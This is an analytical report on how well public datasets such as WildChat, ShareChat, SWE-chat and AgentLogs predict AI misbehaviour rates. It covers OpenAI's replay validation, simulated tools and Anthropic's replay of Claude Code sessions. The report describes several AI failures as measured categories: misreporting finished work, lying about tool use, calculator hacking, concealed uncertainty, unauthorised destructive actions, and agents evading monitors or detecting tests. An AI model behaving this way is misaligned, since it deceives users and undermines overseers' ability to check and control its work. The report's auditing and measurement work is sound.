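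It also tested whether the differences affect what a model learns. Seegmiller and Preum trained small open models on one part of WildChat and tested them on prompts from another. Their opponents were copies of the same models trained on data that matched the test. GPT-4o judged which answer was better, and the remaining comparisons were mostly ties. The averages over 192 pairings were:

| Difference between the two parts | MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
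|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random samples from the whole dataset scored 0.96, so the differences are much larger than chance would explain. An auditor who uses WildChat should therefore say which months and users the prefixes came from.

The losses are less relevant to an audit because they show how well small models learned to imitate GPT's answers, whereas replay doesn't train the model. They also don't follow the MAUVE scores. Prompts differed less between types of user than between periods, yet models mismatched by user type lost twice as often as models mismatched by period. One possible reason is that heavy users repeat themselves, so a model trained on their prompts had already seen prompts very similar to those in the test. Language may explain some of the regional gap, since one example prompt from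 Paris is in French even though the study was meant to cover only English.

More importantly for an auditor, neither measure shows whether misbehaviour rates would change, since very different prompts can still elicit a failure equally often.

Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts and found that later ones tended to be longer, with more instructions about format. Hicke and Tomlinson, who could follow individual Copilot users, found that each user's habits hardly changed, and that most of the trend came from new users who behaved differently from the start. If the same is true of other chatbots, old conversations are out of date largely because they lack the people who arrived later, rather than because earlier users have learned to write better prompts.

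### LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat

LMSYS-Chat-1M is about as large as WildChat's first release. It contains a million conversations with 25 models, recorded on the website that hosted the Vicuna chatbot and Chatbot Arena. In the Arena, a user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) conclude in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that people used LMSYS mainly to evaluate models and WildChat to get tasks done. LMSYS prompts were shorter and more often ill-defined, and when users praised an answer, they were often encouraging a model that had begun to comply with a jailbreak attempt.

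Models refused about 2.5% of the time in Liu and colleagues' samples from LMSYS and less than 1% in those from WildChat. Users' prompts may not explain the whole difference, because some models on LMSYS were unusually strict. Kireyev found that Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts there. The testers on LMSYS also were not especially crude. OpenAI's filter flagged 3.1% of their messages in a small sample, about half the share in WildChat.

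An auditor has few ways to correct for these biases. LMSYS has no timestamps or user identifiers, so the auditor can't select recent conversations or check whether a few people wrote most of them. Users could also change the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, and the dataset doesn't record those settings.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the artificial website by collecting conversations that people had made public with the "share" function of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini or Claude. The team found the links by searching the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, so a conversation could enter the dataset only if its user shared it and the Archive recorded the link. The dataset contains 142,808 conversations with an average of 4.6 turns. Some include features of the original products, such as the sources cited by Perplexity and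 Grok or the reasoning displayed by Claude and Grok.

ShareChat's users weren't writing for a research project, but they could read the answers before deciding to share them. WildChat's users had to agree before the model wrote anything. People probably share answers that impressed them or were absurdly wrong and leave out the ordinary ones, so counting failures in ShareChat's original answers would give a rate with an unknown bias. Replay reduces this problem by replacing the final answer, but the earlier answers stay in the prefix, and the subject is still one the user was willing to show people. OpenAI's filter flagged only 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, less than half the share in WildChat.

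| | WildChat, first release | WildChat-4.8M, public version | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1.04 million | 3.2 million | 1 million | 142,808 |
| Dates | April 2023 to May 2024 | March 2023 to July 2025 | No timestamps | April 2023 to October 2025 |
| Models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1 mini and others | 25 models | Five companies' chatbots, 72% ChatGPT |
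| Consent | Twice, before chatting | Before chatting | Under the website's terms | User shared the link afterwards |
| Average turns | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Tools | None | None | None | Some citations, reasoning and code |
| Main bias | Enthusiasts, fiction, sexual content | Automated prompts, flagged content missing | People testing models | Conversations people wanted to show |

### What each dataset can stand in for

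A public prefix may differ from a model's current traffic because it is old, came from different kinds of people, or was partly written by another model. Newer conversations help with age. To correct for differences in the user population, an auditor can give more weight to underrepresented subjects, but this requires knowing roughly how common each subject is in the real traffic, and developers publish limited figures on that.

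The model that produced the original conversation matters most when the prefix includes its earlier answers. About 61% of user messages in WildChat's first release follow an answer from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Using only opening messages avoids these answers but misses any failures that develop later in a conversation.

None of the four datasets isolates any one of these causes. Even a comparison of early and late WildChat conversations mixes them, because by January 2024 more conversations were using GPT-4 than GPT-3.5.

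WildChat's first release is the most plausible substitute for ordinary text conversations with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has tested it for this purpose. WildChat-4.8M has more recent prompts, but an auditor would need to account for its automated traffic and use the restricted version for disallowed content. LMSYS-Chat-1M is better suited to studying how a model responds to people who are testing it than to studying everyday use.

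ShareChat is useful for longer conversations and for some product features. It is also the only one of the four datasets that includes conversations from other companies' own products, but it has just 946 conversations from Claude, with 4,251 turns in total. If Claude misreported its work as often as GPT-5.4 did in ChatGPT, an auditor who replayed all of those turns could expect to find about 11 cases.

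## How well WildChat predicts OpenAI's production rates

Gupta and colleagues stress that WildChat does not represent ChatGPT's users, though they consider it probably the best public dataset available. An unrepresentative sample can still give the right rate if the model misbehaves about as often in those conversations as in production. In June 2026, OpenAI tested this on its own models by comparing the rates it measured on WildChat with those in its private ChatGPT traffic.

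OpenAI published the results in a paper and a companion post. The paper, by Williams and colleagues, covers GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The post, by Sheahan and Carroll, adds two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and mostly uses different statistics.

### The test

For each model, OpenAI's researchers drew about 100,000 conversations at random from WildChat's first release, deleted the last answer in each and had the model write a new one. The same graders that had labelled OpenAI's production answers then labelled the new ones. The WildChat estimate for each category was the share of new answers they flagged. The researchers compared these estimates with production rates from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

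Sheahan and Carroll saw little reason to expect WildChat to predict OpenAI's production rates well. People who agree to publish their conversations may avoid sensitive subjects, and WildChat is two to three years older than the traffic it was meant to predict. About 67% of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages. In 3%, the user only said hello, so around 3,000 of the 100,000 replays gave the model almost no chance to misbehave.

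OpenAI also sampled the two datasets differently. In its private simulations, it picks user messages at random, so a long conversation is more likely to be sampled than a short one. It took only the last exchange of each selected WildChat conversation. Some of the error may come from this difference rather than from WildChat's users.

These are the main results:

| | Paper | Companion post |
|---|---|---|
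| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Categories | 20 | 19 |
| Average error, WildChat | 2.44× | – |
| Average error, recent private data | 1.75× | – |
| Picks the better of two models | 63.9% | – |
| Correlation with production rates | – | 0.65 |
| Slope of the best-fit line | – | 1.2 |
| Range containing 95% of errors | – | 1.04 orders of magnitude |
| Average rank correlation within a category | – | 0.57 |

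The lists of categories differ slightly too. The post includes biological risk, which the paper doesn't track, and leaves out evaluation awareness and sexual content involving minors.

### An average error of 2.44×

Multiplicative error measures how many times too high or too low an estimated rate is. WildChat's error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent ChatGPT conversations, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00014). Because both estimates cover the same models and use the same categories, the gap is a fair indication of how much accuracy an auditor loses by using older conversations from another website instead of recent ones from the product.

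Judging from the figures Williams and colleagues report, the averages appear to be geometric means, though they don't specify this. A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the errors, which gives large errors less influence. For GPT-5.4's 20 forecasts from private data, the paper's rounded rates give a geometric mean of 1.75× and an ordinary mean of 2.6×. Almost all of that difference comes from calculator hacking, where the forecast was off by a factor of 21. An average of 2.44× could also include a few errors many times larger.

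To judge whether 2.44× is good, it helps to know how well an auditor could do without any conversations. The first and third rows below are calculated from the paper's rounded rates, again with geometric means:

| Method | Models | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing 27 per 100,000 for every category | GPT-5.4 | 3.4× |
| Replaying WildChat | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 2.44× |
| Copying GPT-5.2's production rates | GPT-5.4 | 1.8× |
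| Replaying recent private conversations | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 1.75× |

The guess in the first row uses hindsight, since 27 is the geometric mean of the rates OpenAI later observed. Still, it shows that an error of a factor of two or three is less impressive than it sounds when most of the rates lie between 4 and 260 per 100,000.

Judging by the third row, an auditor who knew GPT-5.2's production rates would probably have estimated GPT-5.4's rates better by copying them than by running 100,000 WildChat replays. The comparison is rough because the rows cover different models, and copied rates can't reveal a new kind of failure. But for known failures, last year's rates from the developer may be more useful than a large public dataset.

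### What the correlations measure

The correlation of 0.65 measures whether categories with high rates on WildChat also have high rates in production. The post presumably calculates it on a logarithmic scale, as the paper does for its own correlation. Squaring 0.65 gives 0.42, so WildChat's rates account for about 42% of the variation in production rates. The corresponding correlation for the paper's 60 forecasts from private data was 0.91.

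Correlation does not reveal a bias that multiplies every estimate by the same factor. If every WildChat rate were exactly five times too high, the correlation would still be 1, and so would the slope of the best-fit line on a logarithmic scale. The slope shows only whether the ratios between categories are the same in both datasets. Sheahan and Carroll describe their slope of 1.2 as close to proportional. If they plotted production rates against WildChat rates, that slope means a tenfold difference between categories on WildChat corresponds to roughly a sixteenfold difference in production.

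Like the 0.91 for private data, the 0.65 owes much to an order of common and rare failures that hardly changes between models. The rank correlation of 0.57 avoids this problem by looking at one category at a time. Within each of 18 categories, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models by their production rates and again by their WildChat rates. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's coefficient,

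$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones score about 0 and reversed ones score −1. With five models, the formula reduces to $1-\sum d_i^2/20$. If WildChat swapped the best and the third-best model and got everything else right, the squared differences would add up to $4+0+4=8$ and the coefficient would be 0.6. The actual average was slightly below that.

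Every model in such a ranking answers the same prefixes, and the same grader scores the answers, so a peculiarity of WildChat that affects all models alike cannot produce the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll found that agreement this strong would also be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.00002). The agreement is better evidence for WildChat than the correlation across categories, because it shows that the replays detect differences between models.

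In a simpler test on three models, the paper measures how often WildChat correctly identifies which of two models has the lower rate. It was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0025), but an auditor who published these verdicts for individual categories would be wrong more than a third of the time.

For disallowed content, replaying private conversations correctly predicted the direction of change between consecutive models in 20 of 27 cases (74%), and OpenAI's Challenging Prompts did so in 16 of 27 (59%). WildChat's 63.9% lies between the two, though the comparison is loose because the sets of categories differ. It is still useful to outsiders, who can read the Challenging Prompts scores in OpenAI's system cards without replaying anything.

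Other kinds of test can also rank models roughly correctly while getting their rates of behavior wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of metagaming (reasoning about how they are being overseen) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production.

### From 24 cases to a production rate

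Suppose an auditor replays 100,000 WildChat prefixes through a new OpenAI model and the grader flags 24 answers for some misbehaviour. The obvious estimate of the production rate is 24 per 100,000. The average error from the paper suggests a range of

$$\frac{24}{2.44}\approx 10 \quad\text{to}\quad 24\times 2.44\approx 59 \text{ per } 100{,}000.$$

This range only describes an error of typical size, so the true rate will often fall outside it. For a range that should usually contain the true rate, the auditor can turn to the post, where 95% of the errors were within 1.04 orders of magnitude. Since $10^{1.04}$ is about 11, the range becomes

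$$\frac{24}{11}\approx 2 \quad\text{to}\quad 24\times 11\approx 263 \text{ per } 100{,}000,$$

with the unrounded factor of 10.96 used for the upper end. Of the 20 production rates that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, 19 lie within that range. At this level of confidence, the replay has told the auditor little about the rate that a list of GPT-5.4's other failures would not have suggested.

Running more replays would barely change the factor of 11, because most of it comes from differences between the replays and real use. If the 24 cases are independent, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 15 to 36 per 100,000. Ten times as many replays would narrow that interval to roughly a third of its width.

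The factor of 11 is uncertain. Five models and 19 categories give 95 predictions, so only about five of them determine where the outer 5% begins. The predictions also share prefixes, graders and a developer, and the spread could differ for a sixth model or a new category.

Sheahan and Carroll describe these errors as "just 1.86x larger" than those from replaying each model's own production conversations. If 1.86 is the ratio of the error factors, even perfectly matched conversations would leave a 95% range of about 6× in either direction. If it is the ratio of the errors in orders of magnitude, that range would be about 3.6×. Either way, a good part of the uncertainty comes from the replay and the measurement, and a better public dataset could not remove it.

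### The rarest failures

A sample of 100,000 answers also limits which failures an auditor can detect at all. If a misbehaviour has a rate of $p$ and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no case in $N$ answers is $(1-p)^N$. For a 95% chance of at least one case, this must be no more than 0.05:

$$(1-p)^N \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \ge 1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

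With $N=100{,}000$, the detection floor is about 3 per 100,000, as Sheahan and Carroll also calculate. They say the method can estimate rates down to 1 per 100,000, because a single flagged answer corresponds to that rate. But if a failure's true rate is 1 per 100,000, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in the sample and the auditor will record a zero.

Several of GPT-5.4's production rates are close to this floor. The rate was 3.7 per 100,000 for unsafe help with self-harm, 4.6 for extremism, and 5.2 for reinforcing delusions and similar beliefs. If the rates on WildChat were the same, an auditor could expect about four or five cases in each category. A difference of two or three cases between two models would mean very little, even though these are among the failures the public might care about most.

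A count of zero also needs careful wording because it only lets the auditor reasonably conclude that the rate on WildChat is below about 3 per 100,000. For a claim about ChatGPT, the auditor also has to allow for the proxy's error, and a factor of 11 would raise the limit to about 33 per 100,000. GPT-5.4's rate was below that higher limit in 11 of the 20 categories OpenAI tracked.

An auditor with a larger budget could replay all 1.04 million conversations in WildChat's first release, which would lower the floor to about 0.3 per 100,000. That figure is optimistic because it assumes the conversations are independent, and many are by the same people.

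### Without the chain of thought

Both reports repeat the WildChat measurement without showing the grader the chain of thought, because outsiders rarely have it. The graders for disallowed content never used it, so this affects only the misalignment categories:

| Average error, misalignment categories | With chain of thought | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, three models | 2.5× | 3.1× |
| Companion post, five models | 3.6× | 4.0× |

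The loss looks modest, and in the paper it is not statistically significant (p = 0.115). But the test used at most nine categories and could easily have missed a real loss of this size, so the result is weak evidence that the chain of thought doesn't matter.

The average also masks large differences between categories. For "concealed uncertainty", in which a model presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete, hiding the chain of thought made the error about three times as large. For example, if a user asks whether a reference is genuine, the model might note in its reasoning that it cannot tell, then answer yes. Without the reasoning, the grader has nothing to compare the answer with. Concealed uncertainty is also one of the most common failures OpenAI tracks, at 246.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, so the larger error is a serious weakness in an outsider's audit.

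The definitions of fabricated facts and evaluation awareness include the chain of thought, so an outsider who can't see it can only measure something related, such as how often the model makes false statements. Sheahan and Carroll accept that hiding the reasoning probably invalidates measurements that depend on the model's intent.

The table also shows that, with the chain of thought visible, the average error is 2.5× in the paper and 3.6× in the post. According to the post, its extra models may make some numbers "vary slightly". If those models account for the whole difference, and the categories were otherwise comparable, their average error must have been around 5× or 6×. WildChat's accuracy would then vary by a factor of two or more between models from the same developer. The post's claim of "roughly 3x error on average" applies only to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

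### A failure that WildChat's own models could not show

The prefixes in WildChat come from 2023 and 2024, but they can also bring out newer failures. One example is calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool for arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the chatbots that WildChat's users talked to had no browser. Sheahan and Carroll report that when GPT-5.1 answered WildChat's prefixes, it did this at a rate similar to its rate in ChatGPT.

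So a prefix can elicit a failure without containing that failure or even the tool involved. A question with some arithmetic was apparently enough, and people asked those in 2023 too.

The result is encouraging, but calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was an easy case. It was the most common misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's study, far above the detection floor, and the researchers already had a grader for it. They showed that WildChat could reproduce the rate of a known failure, but not that an auditor who had never heard of calculator hacking would have noticed it among 100,000 answers.

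Finding calculator hacking also depended on giving GPT-5.1 a browser tool. An auditor who sends the same prefixes through the API without one will find no calculator hacking, however representative the prefixes are. OpenAI's own 21-fold underestimate for GPT-5.4 suggests that the software around the tool can matter as much as the tool itself.

### What changes for an outsider

Sheahan and Carroll conclude that their results "validate public deployment simulation", but they validate WildChat only when OpenAI uses it. An outsider has to use the API, write new graders and work without the chain of thought. Of these constraints, OpenAI tested only the lack of the chain of thought.

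Let $\hat r_c(X\to W)$ be the rate that an outsider measures on WildChat, and $r_c(X\to W)$ the rate that OpenAI measures on the same prefixes. The outsider's full error is then a product:

$$\frac{\hat r_c(X\to W)}{r_c(X)}=\frac{\hat r_c(X\to W)}{r_c(X\to W)}\times\frac{r_c(X\to W)}{r_c(X)}.$$

OpenAI's experiment measured the second factor, which averaged 2.44×, but nobody has published a measurement of the first. If the API and the outsider's graders double the apparent rate in a category where WildChat already makes it 2.44 times too high, the estimate will be 4.9 times too high. If they halve it, the two errors will partly cancel and the estimate will be only 1.2 times too high. An outsider's error in a particular category could therefore be smaller than the published figure. Across many categories, though, an extra source of error usually makes estimates worse, so outsiders' average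 error is probably larger than 2.44×.

The serving stack is one part of the first factor. According to the post, OpenAI measured both the WildChat and the production rates with its "full safety-sampling stack", so that the results describe the deployed system and not the model alone. The post doesn't explain what this stack includes. It's also unclear how this fits with the paper, where Williams and colleagues suspect that a difference between the replay and production software caused most of their largest errors. Perhaps the safety filters and graders were the same but the software that generated the answers was different. Either way, OpenAI imitated ChatGPT much more closely than an outsider can through an API, which may lack ChatGPT's system prompt, tools and filters.

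An auditor's grader could also introduce error by classifying responses differently from OpenAI's. The paper describes each category in one sentence, such as "Disallowed sexual content", so an auditor would have to decide what OpenAI disallows, and reasonable people could decide quite differently. The two toxicity filters that WildChat's creators used disagreed about most of the user messages that either one flagged. A similar disagreement between an auditor's grader and OpenAI's could add an error as large as the one from using WildChat.

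Using a different grader from OpenAI's matters less when the auditor only wants to rank models. If the auditor's grader flags twice as many answers as OpenAI's for every model, the ranking stays the same. A missing system prompt or tool is more likely to change the ranking, because one model may depend on it more than another.

The cost of grading may also lead an outsider to use a cheaper grader or fewer replays. With one grader per category, OpenAI's 19 categories require 1.9 million labels for each model, and the paper's graders ran GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort. Cutting the sample to 10,000 replays would raise the detection floor to 30 per 100,000, which is above the production rates of half of GPT-5.4's tracked failures.

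One experiment in the post resembles an outsider's audit. OpenAI sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models through their APIs, but it used a much vaguer grader and did not check the resulting rates against production.

### Who has checked the results

OpenAI developed the method, ran the test and holds the only copy of the production data. It publishes aggregate rates but keeps the conversations private, for good reasons, so outsiders can't recount the cases or try another grader on them. OpenAI also didn't include WildChat's accuracy among the three hypotheses it registered before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, so the p-values in this part of the work deserve less weight than those from a registered test.

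It isn't clear which result would have suited OpenAI, because it could use accurate predictions to argue that outsiders don't need its logs, or inaccurate ones to dismiss critical audits that rely on public data. The published account reports unflattering results, including much larger errors in agent-related categories. OpenAI presents audits with WildChat as a complement to the developer's own simulations.

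No outside group appears to have published a replication or detailed critique of the WildChat results since June 2026. Press coverage, such as The Decoder's, relays OpenAI's account of the research.

Outsiders could gather part of the missing evidence without access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues published GPT-5.4's production rates in all 20 categories, so an independent group could replay WildChat through the API, apply its own graders and compare its estimates with those rates. This would measure both factors of the outsider's error at once, as long as OpenAI keeps that version of GPT-5.4 available.

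## Why the proxy weakens for tool use and agents

A chat model needs only the conversation to write its next answer. An *agent* is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a command line or a browser, and using each result to choose the next call. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a failing test runs the test, reads the error message, edits a file and runs the test again. Whether it repairs the code or quietly deletes the test may depend on the error it gets on the third attempt, which the user's message doesn't reveal.

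The formula for prevalence therefore needs another variable. Let $s$ be the state of everything the agent can reach when it starts work, including files, code and network services. Then

$$r_c(X)=\sum_{h,s} D_X(h,s)\,q_c(X,h,s).$$

WildChat supplies $h$ without $s$. Sometimes the missing $s$ hardly matters, as with GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, which required only a browser call. But Williams and colleagues point out that a typical agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls. Many of these calls change something that later calls depend on. Small flaws in a replay add up. If a substitute for the tools returned a realistic result for a hypothetical 99% of calls, only about 13% of sessions with 200 calls would be realistic throughout.

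Giving the model real tools doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can easily restore every file and website to its earlier state, and an unreleased model with access to live systems might cause the leak or damage that the test is meant to forecast.

### The "37×" figure

Sheahan and Carroll marked six of their 19 categories as the most relevant to agents: misrepresenting work completion, promising background tasks, fabricated facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealed uncertainty. They report that WildChat's "raw multiplicative errors were about 37× larger" for these six than for the other 13. They don't define the comparison, and it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× across all the misalignment categories.

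There are eight misalignment categories, including the six marked ones, and a multiplicative error can't be smaller than 1×. Even if WildChat had predicted the other two perfectly, the average error for the six would be at most

$$\frac{8\times 3.6-2\times 1}{6}\approx 4.5.$$

With geometric means, the limit is $3.6^{8/6}\approx 5.5$. The average for the other 13 categories can't be below 1× either, so the errors for the six categories should be at most about five times as large, not 37 times.

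The two figures may use different averages. Five models and six categories give 30 predictions, and a few errors in the hundreds would raise their ordinary mean far more than their geometric mean. Most of the predictions could then be tolerable and a few useless. The post doesn't give the errors for each category, so an auditor can conclude only that WildChat does worse on these six categories, by an uncertain amount.

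Recent private conversations predicted the same categories much better. For GPT-5.4, the paper's rounded rates give a geometric mean error of 2.2× for the six categories and 1.6× for the other 14 the paper tracks. Calculator hacking accounts for the whole difference, and without it the mean error for the remaining five is 1.4×. So these failures don't seem especially hard to forecast from recent ChatGPT traffic. This supports Sheahan and Carroll's explanation that the problem is WildChat's short conversations, which rarely involve agents, though the evidence comes from only one model.

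Some of the six are also only loosely "agentic", since a model can fabricate a fact or conceal its uncertainty without using any tool. The production rates came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex. The comparison therefore shows that WildChat has trouble predicting rates for a chat product with some tools. Its error for a real coding agent could be larger, and Williams and colleagues say agentic products would need separate validation.

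### How OpenAI simulates tools

OpenAI had a second model write the tools' replies so that it could replay agent sessions without touching live systems. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, sampled from traffic for which they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.4 had produced the original sessions. In the replay, GPT-5.5 took over for the final turn, and a copy of GPT-5.4 supplied the results of its tool calls.

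The simulator had four aids, some of which an outsider could also obtain:

| Aid | What the simulator does with it | Could an outsider get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The original session | Repeats the recorded result for an identical call, and adapts it for a similar one | Only if someone has published the session |
| The codebase as it was at the time | Runs commands that need no network and returns their real output | Mostly, for public projects, but without files that the developer never uploaded |
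| A database of past tool calls and replies | Looks up what a tool's replies normally look like | Partly, from published sessions |
| Read-only access to network services | Finds out what a request would probably have returned | Public websites as they are now, but not a company's internal services |

The original session is useful partly because it records what went wrong, such as a brief service outage. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misalignment, so a simulator whose tools always work could make an agent look better behaved than it is. The original session helps less when the new model's actions differ greatly from the old one's.

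To measure realism, the team showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same opening and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random. Each aid the team tested also appeared to help by itself.

Over eight rounds, the team alternated between improving the judge's instructions and the simulator's. But both were the same model, so they may share weaknesses, and a different judge might have detected more.

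For an audit, it matters more whether the replay gives the right rates. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex traffic, the misalignment rates agreed with the real ones "just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI. This tested the simulated tools, since the model and the prefixes stayed the same. In most categories, the replay with GPT-5.5 predicted more misalignment than GPT-5.4 had shown, but neither the paper nor the post compares this forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

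An outsider could build a rougher version of this system for public software projects, but reproducing work inside a company would be much harder because the code, internal services and original sessions are private.

### Anthropic's replay of Claude Code sessions

Anthropic has also used private agent sessions to compare models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes a test based on internal sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

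The researchers looked for sessions in which Mythos Preview or an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had taken a destructive action without explicit permission. Examples include deleting files, stopping other jobs and forcing changes through Git, the software that keeps a project's history. They cut each session just before that action and had both models generate one action from there. A language model then judged whether each new action was clearly destructive, borderline or neither.

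This design needs no simulated tools because the transcript already contains every earlier tool result, and the judge can assess the proposed action without anyone carrying it out. However, the test covers only one step, so it can't show how often a model would reach such a situation on its own or what it would do next.

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both acted destructively less than half the time, even though every session had originally gone wrong at that point. Mythos Preview did so less often, whichever model's sessions supplied the prefixes. But the size of the difference was "very sensitive" to the source of the prefixes, so an auditor who had sessions from only one model could rank the models correctly but badly misjudge the difference between them.

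Anthropic chose the sessions because they had gone wrong, so these rates don't estimate prevalence. Its monitoring of internal use better indicates how common such failures are, though it covers different behaviours. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 completions, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000. Both were more common in earlier versions of Mythos Preview than in the final one. An auditor would need about 1.5 million replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs once in 500,000 completions.

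Replaying known failures may also make a new model look better than it is. Anthropic acknowledges this problem with a related test that continues real sessions, because a new model might behave just as badly, but in situations where the old models behaved well. Anthropic didn't think the models differed enough for this to affect its own results much.

The system card also shows how hard it is to make an agent test realistic. An external tester reproduced real deployment tasks using testing software and asked Mythos Preview to tell the reproductions from real deployment data. The model was right 78% of the time, so it could apparently still detect a difference.

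### Public records of agent sessions

Outsiders have access to some real agent sessions, mainly because many programmers already work in public repositories. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public code repositories. The developers had installed Entire, a program that logs sessions with coding agents and links them to the resulting code. The logs include users' prompts, the agent's replies, tool calls and results, and sometimes the agent's reasoning. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

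Entire doesn't publish a session if the user abandons all of the agent's work, so SWE-chat probably lacks many of the worst failures. Baumann and colleagues rated the average session 73.2 out of 100 for success. If unpublished failures made up a fifth of all sessions and each scored zero, the true average would be 58.6. The users are also early adopters of a new tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository.

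*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) is much larger and includes failed sessions. It contains 635,886 agent sessions from 40,565 repositories, with prompts, reasoning text, and tool calls and their results. The sessions come from the code-hosting site GitHub, which runs agents on its own servers and displays their logs publicly when the project is public. The developers did not have to opt in.

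GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs in AgentLogs. The underlying model was Claude in 56.4% of sessions and a GPT model in 17.5%, and it is not recorded in a quarter of sessions. The dataset has no sessions from private repositories or from agents running on developers' computers. The project's standing instructions to the agent are often missing from the session record and may be hard to recover from the log, which makes a faithful replay more difficult.

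There are also several smaller sources. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines part of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions that programmers had exported with SpecStory and left in public repositories. The sessions contain prompts, replies and tool calls. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) uses public records of the agent's steps behind 7,581 proposed code changes. People can publish their own agent history with a tool called DataClaw. TraceLab is of little use for replay because its creators removed the prompts, tool inputs and agent output before releasing it.

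*SWE-Together* (2026) and *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) use recorded sessions to simulate the user as well. *SWE-Together* turns the sessions into tasks that an agent can carry out while the simulated user responds. This could help auditors test more than one turn, though a simulated user adds another possible source of error.

All of these collections are about programming, so they are little help in auditing an agent that manages email or books travel. No one appears to have compared any of them with the rates of misbehaviour in a developer's production traffic.

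Auditors can at least check whether the sessions have a similar shape to private ones. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, published totals for a sample of GitHub Copilot's traffic from June 2026. It contains 761 million model calls, with nearly one tool call for each. Richards and colleagues put the number of conversations in that study at 13.5 million and the number of user turns at 95.1 million. Dividing the published totals gives these approximate averages:

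| | Copilot's private traffic | SWE-chat | AgentLogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User requests per conversation | 7 | 13 | 1.7 |
| Tool calls per request | 8 | 9 | 46 |

SWE-chat is close to Copilot's traffic in the amount of work per request, while AgentLogs consists of much longer unsupervised runs. An auditor might therefore prefer SWE-chat for studying ordinary use of a coding assistant and AgentLogs for studying unsupervised agents.

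Baumann and colleagues similarly compared SWE-chat with Anthropic's published statistics on Claude Code. Turn lengths were broadly consistent, but the agent stopped to ask for clarification much less often in SWE-chat. An agent's behavior can therefore differ even between two sets of sessions from the same product.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), from the research organisation Transluce, comes closest to testing misbehaviour rates. Transluce applied the same graders to SWE-chat and to its own private agent sessions. One grader checked for overselling, such as declaring unfinished work done, and the other for monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a review or monitoring process without permission.

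| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Overselling was about 18 times as common in the public SWE-chat data as in Transluce's transcripts. That ratio is imprecise because 0.1% of Transluce's 3,627 graded transcripts is only about four cases. Transluce also graded the original sessions instead of replaying them with one model, so differences between the agents may explain part of the gap. Its staff may also have set easier tasks or supervised their agents more closely. But an auditor who used SWE-chat's rate to estimate Transluce's would have made a far larger error than WildChat's average for ChatGPT.

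## Whether a proxy built from ChatGPT use works for other developers

An auditor who replays WildChat through Claude or Gemini is using conversations that people had with OpenAI's models to estimate what happens among another company's users. OpenAI's results don't show how large the error in that estimate would be. Williams and colleagues suggest using WildChat to audit "both OpenAI and non-OpenAI models", but add that it may predict OpenAI's models better than others' because it came from older ChatGPT use. They ask other developers to measure how well public data predicts their own models' behaviour.

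### How WildChat might favour OpenAI's models

WildChat's users may resemble ChatGPT's. They came to the researchers' website for free access to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and many probably used ChatGPT too, or would have if they could. A company whose customers are mostly programmers, or mostly want a search engine, will have a different mix of conversations.

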